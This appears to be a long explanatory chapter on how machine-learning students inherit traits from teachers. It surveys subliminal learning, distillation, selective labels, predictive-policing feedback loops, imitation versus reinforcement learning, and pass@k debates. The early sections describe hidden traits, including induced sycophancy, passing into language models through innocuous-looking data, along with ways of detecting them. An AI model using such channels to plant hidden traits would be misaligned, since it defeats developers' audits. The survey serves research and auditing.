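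Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, dispute that this holds in general. Students imitated the vector when it had been added to their teacher, but not when their teacher had been given a written instruction, although they acquired the preference about as well or better from instructed teachers. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Hadley and Gultepe took their vectors from questions about each animal, whereas Blank's team took theirs from the instruction. The students may have learned a vector that Hadley and Gultepe were not looking for. However, Hadley and Gultepe also tried and failed to train a steering vector directly on the numbers from instructed teachers.

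More complex traits seem to need more than one vector. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random network, and its student partly learned to do the same from unrelated text. The student had to be trained to match the teacher's probabilities, because from sampled words it learned only the format of the answers. A steering vector optimised for the task did as well as the student on familiar inputs. On inputs outside the training range, the vector explained 11 percent of the variation in the correct answers, compared with 29 percent for the student. Blank and colleagues acknowledge that their vector does not account for the whole effect.

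Hadley and Gultepe think the trait affects the numbers through accidental connections in the weights. If so, adding random noise to the weights should create more of these connections and strengthen the transfer. They tested this by using a noisy model as both teacher and student. The change in preference grew by a factor of 1.9 for a Gemma model and 1.3 for a Llama model. Adding noise to a base model therefore does not protect against the transfer if teacher and student share the noisy copy.

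### Is it an artefact of low-rank fine-tuning?

Most of these experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap method of fine-tuning. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here α sets the strength of the change, and the rank r limits the number of independent directions in which it can act. For a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix, rank 8 means training 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

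Nief and colleagues found that the transfer first rises and then falls as the rank increases. For students of a wolf-loving teacher, the share of answers naming a wolf was:

| Rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers naming a wolf | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 46.3% | 22.0% | 10.3% |

The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. The rank-32 student named a wolf in 50.4 percent of answers with the prompt used in its training, but in 12.9 percent with an empty one. Switching off the trained adapter at the word "Qwen" in that training prompt removed most of the effect. Nief's team concludes that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of LoRA settings and context.

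Blank's team likewise saw no transfer under full fine-tuning in three language models. They also saw none with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses the same step size for every weight. They did see transfer with optimisers such as Adam that adjust the step size for each weight.

Traits can transfer without LoRA, though LoRA clearly affects how strongly they do. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that a preference transferred in Pythia-160M, a small language model, under full fine-tuning with plain SGD. SGD needed a much higher learning rate than Adam. The digit networks didn't use LoRA either.

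*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) helps to explain why the results vary so much. Hu's team searched for the system prompt that made the original model best predict a teacher's numbers. In the standard Qwen tests, 18 of the 20 prompts they recovered named the teacher's animal. The method also worked on numbers from Llama models whose students had acquired almost no preference, so the trait was in the data but the students had not picked it up in training. When the team added 16 meaningless tokens to the students' system prompt, or trained only the table that converts tokens into activations, the Llama students acquired the preference too.

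A student's failure to pick up a trait is weak evidence that a data set is safe, because a different training method may still transfer the trait. Engineers who must start a student from its teacher's base model can't rely on full fine-tuning to prevent hidden traits from transferring. Hu's search can check a data set before training, but it requires a model that can put the hidden instruction into words.

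### Transfer between different base models

Tang and colleagues also tested which parts of "the same model" matter. They used families of models that differ in their random weights before pretraining, in the order of the pretraining data, or in both. For each pair of teacher and student, they trained students with many settings and counted those that ended with a stronger preference than every control student:

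| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among these (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same random weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different random weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

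Traits do transfer between different models, but the effect is usually small. The medians overstate it because they exclude students that did not beat every control. Sharing the random starting weights helped in the Pythia family, but in the OLMo family it gave no advantage over sharing the pretraining text (medians of 2.1 and 3.4 points).

Part of the signal is simply how often each number appears. Tang's team replaced each teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern within a list. Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the original effect, and OLMo students 5 to 36 percent. A student with different starting weights could also learn these frequencies, but would not necessarily connect them with the same animal.

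Traits can also pass through vocabulary, which doesn't require shared starting weights. Models trained on similar text give related words similar positions in the output layer, so training that makes a name's neighbours more likely also makes the name more likely. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026), the student's probability for a name the teacher favoured rose to 0.40 on average, even though the student's training loss left that name out. Separating the name from its neighbours in the output layer stopped the transfer, while an equally large random edit did not.

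Choosing a student from another model family should greatly reduce the transfer of traits through numbers. It gives less protection when the student learns from ordinary prose or from the teacher's probabilities, because both can carry associations that models have in common. Traits can also pass between families through examples that the teacher selects but doesn't write. Hu and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic and had it choose examples from an existing preference dataset. Training on these examples made even unrelated models more sycophantic.

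### Related traits and images

A student may acquire a trait similar to the teacher's instead of the same one. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers preferences for particular colours, animals or cities and measured how much the student's probability of giving each of 30 possible answers increased. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, at least one other answer gained more than the teacher's preferred answer, and in 508 of these, the answers that gained more included one from the same group, such as a similar colour. Testing only for the teacher's exact trait can miss such a change.

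Amjith and colleagues found that students can learn the topic of a teacher's preference without learning whether the teacher likes or dislikes it. Students of a teacher told to hate cats still named a cat as an animal they love in 39 percent of answers, almost as often as students of the cat-loving teacher. The attitude did carry over for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65 percent of answers when their teacher loved it and 3 percent when their teacher hated it.

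The same study tested whether training on numbers affects how a model handles images. Its Qwen model processes both text and pictures, and interprets prompts for the image generator Qwen-Image. After training on numbers alone, 53 of 56 students represented unrelated pictures as slightly more like their teacher's topic. When Amjith's team put a student whose teacher's topic was cats into the image generator, the share of pictures showing a cat rose by 8.9 percentage points for the prompt "My favorite cute creature." Preferences for colours and artistic styles hardly affected the pictures. A model that picks up a hidden trait can therefore carry it into a larger system whose other parts never trained on the teacher's output, so engineers need to know where every component they reuse came from.

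### Hidden abilities that a fresh student loses

Starting from new random weights has the opposite effect. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), by Lee and colleagues, concerns models trained to suppress an ability, such as using Korean. Suppression changes what a model writes, but much of the ability can remain in its weights, and a little retraining may bring it back.

Lee's team used such suppressed models as teachers for students with random starting weights. The students trained on the same data as the original models, including the Korean text, but learned to match their suppressed teachers' outputs. The team then tried to retrain the ability in the teachers, the students and models that had never seen the relevant data. The ability was harder to restore in the students than in their teachers because much of what the teachers still hid was missing from the students.

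A student with new weights has to learn its abilities from the teacher's outputs, which no longer showed competent Korean. A student that starts from the teacher's weights already has the ability and only needs to stop suppressing it. New weights are therefore a good choice when engineers want to copy a teacher's visible behaviour without what it conceals. The student still picks up visible errors through ordinary distillation, however, and has to repeat the expensive training that starting from a pretrained model would have avoided.

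### Leanings that come from the base model

A student built on a different pretrained model from its teacher's avoids most of the teacher's hidden traits but keeps the biases of its own pretrained model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) shows such inherited biases in reward models, which developers usually build from an existing language model. The researchers had reward models score every token in their vocabulary as a reply to a prompt, then used word lists from psychology to identify the values associated with the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. Reward models built on Llama differed systematically from those built on Gemma.

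The same differences were already present in the probabilities the underlying language models gave to words, both before and after instruction training. To check whether the preference data were responsible, the researchers trained their own reward models from different base models while controlling the source and amount of data, and the differences persisted.

Human labels therefore don't erase the leanings a reward model gets from pretraining. Because its scores shape every answer during reinforcement learning, a leaning of its base model can reach a student from a different model family. To check for this before using the scores, engineers can train reward models from two or more bases on the same labels and have people judge the replies on which the models disagree. This comparison would not reveal a leaning that all the bases share.

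## Actions the old system never tried, and learning from outcomes

Better labels can correct a teacher's wrong answers, but they can't show what would have happened if the old system had acted differently. A lender's records show which accepted applicants repaid their loans, but not whether the applicants it refused would have. If its old rules turned away everyone who was self-employed, the records can't show whether that was a mistake. Having an expert relabel the refused applications wouldn't settle it, because the expert doesn't know who would have repaid either.

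Researchers call it the selective labels problem when a past decision determines which cases have a known outcome. The older name in medicine is verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting acute heart disease, explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if doctors establish the true diagnosis only for patients they chose to examine further. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem for AI in courts, hospitals and banks, where the data come from "the very decision system we seek to improve".

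Lenders have tried to guess how refused applicants would have repaid. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019) adapts self-training so that a model labels some of these applicants and then trains again with those labels. On real credit data, this worked better than ordinary self-training. But the model extrapolates these pseudo-labels from the applicants whom the old rules accepted.

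### Overlap between old and new decisions

A new system can learn from an old system's records only where their decisions overlap, meaning that the old system at least occasionally took the actions the new one would take in the same situation. If π₀(a | x) is the probability that the old system took action a in situation x, and π(a | x) is the probability that the new one would, then overlap requires π₀(a | x) to be above zero wherever π(a | x) is.

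If so, engineers can estimate from the old records how well the new system would have done. The standard method is inverse-propensity weighting, where the propensity is the old system's probability of the action it took:

estimated value = (1/n) Σ rᵢ · π(aᵢ | xᵢ)/π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Here n is the number of records and rᵢ is the outcome of record i. If the old system accepted one in ten applicants of a certain kind and the new one would accept them all, each accepted applicant counts ten times, once for themselves and nine times for the applicants who were refused.

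Suppose 10,000 similar applicants apply, and 80 percent of them would repay. The old system accepts each one with probability p. Engineers want to know what share would repay if the new system accepted everyone:

| p | Applicants accepted, on average | Weight of each | Typical error of the estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 8.9 |
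| 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 | 28 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 10,000 | 89 |
| 0 | 0 | undefined | the estimate is always 0 |

The typical error is the standard deviation, √((0.8/p − 0.64)/10,000). In the row for p = 0.0001, the estimate is 0 percent if no accepted applicant repays, which happens 45 percent of the time. It is 100 percent if one repays and 200 percent if two do. Over many repetitions, the estimates would average the correct 80 percent, but the lender gets only one of them.

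When p = 0, the method fails without warning. The sum contains no repayments from these applicants, so the estimate is the same as if none of them would repay, and more records of the same kind don't help. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) shows that existing methods can fail catastrophically on records with such gaps, and examines three remedies. The lender could forbid the new system any action that the old one never took, consider only new systems that rarely take such actions, or predict the missing outcomes from similar cases. The first two largely preserve the old refusals, and the accuracy of the third depends on how similar the cases are.

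The remaining option is to try the actions missing from the old records. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) uses old records for the actions they cover and runs new trials only for the others. For a lender, a trial means granting some loans that the old rules would have refused, and losing money on a few of them.

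These gaps are normal when the teacher is a set of rules, because a fixed rule takes each action with probability 0 or 1. The braking controller never brakes for a parked truck, so we can't learn what braking would have achieved by reweighting its logs. Human decisions have gaps too. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that overlap is rarely a reasonable assumption, because people whom every decision-maker easily refuses never appear among the cases with known outcomes.

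### When the records omit what the decision-maker knew

Weighting can also fail when overlap holds. Suppose 1,000 applicants look identical in the records, but a loan officer who meets them can tell which 500 have steady work. Of those with steady work, 90 percent would repay, compared with 50 percent of the others. The officer accepts 400 applicants with steady work and 100 without it. Among the 500 accepted, 410 repay (82 percent), although only 70 percent of all 1,000 would. Weighting doesn't correct this, because every applicant had the same 50 percent chance of acceptance given the records, and so gets the same weight. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) gives a realistic case, in which staff may refuse applicants with a court judgment against them even when the scoring model would accept them.

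*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) deals with such hidden information through a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose two bail judges are each randomly assigned 1,000 defendants, and the lenient judge releases 900 while the strict one releases 700. To compare a model with the strict judge, researchers start with the lenient judge's 900 releases, whose outcomes they know, and have the model detain the 200 it rates as most dangerous. If 60 of the remaining 700 commit an offence, compared with 80 of the strict judge's 700, the model has done better at the same release rate.

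Lakkaraju's team tested the method on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. But the method can only make the lenient judge's decisions stricter, so it can't evaluate a model that would release people whom even that judge detains. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that if the decision-maker had information missing from the records, the data may narrow the answer only to a range. It gives exact answers only if the recorded information explains which outcomes are missing and overlap holds everywhere with some margin.

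### Feedback loops in predictive policing

Missing outcomes do more damage when a system's own decisions determine its next training data. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that uses past crime records to decide where police should patrol. In the paper's simplest model, one officer visits one of two districts each day. The chance of visiting a district equals its share of all recorded incidents, and the officer records only the incidents they find there.

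If both districts have the same crime rate, the split of the officer's time between them settles at a random value that depends on the early records. If each district starts with one recorded incident, every split is equally likely in the long run, so 90 to 10 is as likely as 50 to 50.

If the rates differ even slightly, one district eventually gets nearly all the patrols. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to district A and 11 percent of visits to district B. With equal visits, B accounts for 11 of every 21 new incidents, or 52.4 percent, which is its correct share. But once B gets 52.4 percent of the visits, it accounts for 54.8 percent of new incidents, and its share keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues prove that this share is certain to approach 100 percent.

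They found the same runaway effect in a simulation based on Oakland's crime records and estimates of drug use. The busiest district should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols it shared with the next busiest, but it ended up with all of them. Adding residents' crime reports, which don't depend on patrols, reduced the error but didn't remove it.

The proposed correction is to discard incidents in proportion to how often police visit. Suppose patrols go to A on 900 of 1,000 days and to B on 100, and find a crime on 20 percent of visits to either:

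| | Visits | Incidents found | Share discarded | Incidents kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District A | 900 | 180 | 90% | 18 |
| District B | 100 | 20 | 10% | 18 |

The records now correctly show equal crime rates. Ensign and colleagues note that this method is a version of inverse-propensity weighting that drops records instead of weighting them. When they applied it to the input of PredPol, a commercial program, the predictions fluctuated around the correct shares. The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they overlook more crime in one district, the software still learns the wrong rate, and if they never visit a district, there are no records from it to correct.

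### Patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades

When outcomes are known for everyone, they can correct an error that a system trained on expert labels would repeat. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays, usually on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which is decades old and was developed in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The cause could be outside the knee, such as stress, or it could be something inside the knee that the grades don't capture.

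Researchers tested this in 2021 with X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study of 4,172 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained a network to predict the pain that each patient reported, using only the X-ray and ignoring the radiologist's grade. They then compared Black and other patients among 1,295 people whose X-rays the network had not seen:

| Adjusted for | Remaining gap in pain (points) | Share of the gap explained |
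|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.6 | |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 | 9% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 | 43% |

Much of the extra pain therefore had visible signs in the knee that the grades left out. The network's predictions also tracked pain better than the grades did within racial groups, so it had not simply learned to recognise a patient's race. If it had been trained to reproduce the grades, its target would have explained only 9 percent of the gap.

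The choice of patients mattered as well as the choice of label. When the training data included Black patients, the network reduced the gap by about 4.9 times as much as the grades did. When the researchers removed all Black patients but kept the training set the same size, that figure fell to 2.3 times. Training on the outcome still corrected part of the error, but the network needed examples of Black patients to correct the rest.

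The network still explained only 16 percent of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10 percent for the grades, and the researchers could not determine which features of the X-rays it used. Unlike the lender, they had outcomes for people regardless of grade, because the study asked all its participants about pain. Records of pain relief after surgery would have been less useful, because patients with higher grades are more likely to have surgery.

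### Letting the teacher finish the run

In control tasks, an outcome depends on many decisions, and a student needs to know which of them made the difference. DAgger avoids this question by copying the teacher's action, which is why its guarantee starts from the teacher's own cost. AggreVaTe, a later method by two of DAgger's inventors, uses the teacher differently:

1. The student acts until it reaches some situation.
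2. It tries one of the possible actions there.
3. The teacher takes over and finishes the run.
4. Engineers record the final cost, and train the student to prefer actions that lead to low costs.

AggreVaTe requires a teacher that can take over in any situation and finish reasonably well, even if it doesn't know the best action. Engineers must also be able to measure the result.

Suppose a car is approaching a parked truck and a single decision to brake would stop the car. The student compares a run with braking, which ends safely, to a run without it, which ends in a crash, and learns to brake even though the controller never would. But a real stop takes many consecutive decisions. If the controller takes over after the first one, it releases the brake and the car hits the truck anyway. Both runs then end in a crash, so the student learns little from comparing them and inherits the controller's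 failure to brake.

Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, prove that this can happen whenever the teacher is not optimal. Their own method, LOLS, lets the teacher finish a run with probability β and the student finish it otherwise. A student that has begun to keep its foot on the brake can then discover that starting to brake was worthwhile. The guarantee is

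β · (student's cost − teacher's cost) + (1 − β) · S ≤ Tδ

where S is what the student could still save by changing its decisions at one step, added up over all T steps, and δ measures how imperfectly it has learned the costs. S is never negative. If δ is small and the teacher is good, the student does about as well as the teacher and has little to gain from single changes. If the teacher is bad, S can be large, but only if the student is already much better than the teacher.

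The researchers tested this on parsing, the task of working out which word in a sentence each other word depends on. One teacher always made the best available choice, one did so only in obvious cases, and one chose arbitrarily. The table shows the percentage of words that the student attached correctly:

| Teacher | Teacher finishes | Either finishes (LOLS) | Student finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
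| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Good in obvious cases | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Arbitrary | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

With LOLS, replacing the optimal teacher with an arbitrary one lowered the student's score by only 1.1 points. The student's choices were scored against the correct parses, so it could learn which were right even when the teacher's choices were wrong. Relying less on the teacher can slow learning, however. Chang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of updates needed to reach a point where no single change helps grows as 2 to the power T.

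Parsing also makes it easy to try every action from the same starting point, whereas a website testing a new page layout gets a response only to the layout it displayed. For such cases, Chang's team proposes a version that occasionally picks one of the K available actions at random and multiplies its observed loss by K. This is inverse-propensity weighting with a propensity of 1/K, so overlap holds by design. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) adapts these ideas to language models, starting with AggreVaTe-style training and then switching to ordinary reinforcement learning.

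### Go with and without human games

In reinforcement learning, the student finishes every run itself and learns from the result. Because the student does badly at first, developers often begin with imitation. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started with a network trained on about 30 million positions from human games. This network predicted the human player's next move 57 percent of the time. It then played against earlier versions of itself and was trained to favor the moves from games it won. A second network learned from self-play games to predict the winner, and AlphaGo chose its moves by searching ahead using networks like these.

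Reinforcement learning made AlphaGo's first network a much stronger player, but the search worked better with the version trained only to imitate people. DeepMind thought this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and used no human games. It started from random weights and played against itself, choosing each move with a search guided by its own network. The network learned to predict the search's choice and the winner of the game. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

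DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted human moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within a day. A test of agreement with human experts would therefore have ranked the weaker player first. Go is unusually well suited to learning from outcomes, because the rules determine who wins every game and trying a bad move does no harm.

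Even so, programs trained by self-play have blind spots. Researchers trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learned by playing itself, and the opponent won more than 97 percent of their games. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, and KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late. A strong amateur learned the method and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. KataGo can't have inherited this weakness from human players. A likely cause is that the versions of itself it played in training hardly ever attacked this way, so no result corrected how it evaluated such positions.

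### How far reinforcement learning takes language models

Language models also train on outcomes, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the key. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether this gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Much of the argument turns on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each answer to a problem is right with probability q,

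pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a pass@1 of 1 percent and a pass@256 of 92 percent. Training can push the two measures in opposite directions, as with these two invented problems:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

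Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but their starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the success rate on the training problems with one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

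Lucky guesses could inflate the starting model's results, so the researchers read its reasoning on the 25 hardest elementary problems it had solved. It had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of them. Programming showed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) directly checks 29 problems that a small model got right only after training. Before that training, the model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

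Distillation gave a different result. Yue's team tested a model that had learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and it outperformed its starting model at every number of attempts. A teacher can show the student solutions the student would never have sampled, whereas reinforcement learning can only reward what the student produces.

The best evidence on the other side comes from tasks with several dependent steps. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The researchers counted how many of 100 such questions each model could answer at least once in 64 attempts:

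| Model | Questions answered | Gained from the starting model | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77 | | |
| After reinforcement learning | 81 | 5 | 1 |
| After imitating expert searches | 73 | 3 | 7 |

The advantage of reinforcement learning over the starting model grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues saw. But five gains and one loss are weak evidence. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22 percent of the time. On mathematics problems, which it was not trained on, the same model gained three and lost three, so we should expect some gains and losses.

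The difference between reinforcement learning and imitation is better supported. Both models trained on the same 200 problems, but the one trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the imitator couldn't, while the imitator solved only one that the other model couldn't. So imitation doesn't always expand the range of problems a model can solve the way it did in Yue's test. The teacher in that test was a powerful reasoning model, whereas Zhai's imitator learned from a small set of searches constructed from the questions' annotations.

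The two sides may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Zhai and colleagues attribute their gains to a shift towards strategies that the starting model already used, mainly in how it combined the information it found. As with the seven-step problems in on-policy distillation, such a shift can still make a hard problem solvable in practice. Suppose training raises a model's success rate at each of ten steps from 30 to 90 percent. Before training, the model solves the problem about once in 170,000 attempts, so the 256 attempts allowed by pass@256 would almost certainly all fail. After training, it solves the problem in 35 percent of attempts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reconciles the two sides in a similar way, proposing that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model can already do and may produce new behaviour near the edge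 of its competence.

Longer training also seems to matter. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, most of the early improvement came from formatting answers correctly, but 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30.0 to 40.8 percent under a scoring rule lenient about format. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the training methods of the time, and suggest that better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment could change it.

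The difficulty with reinforcement learning is exploration, which is its version of the overlap problem. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and training samples eight answers at a time, fewer than 1 percent of these groups contain a correct answer. When all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing about the problem, because the usual training method compares the answers within a group.
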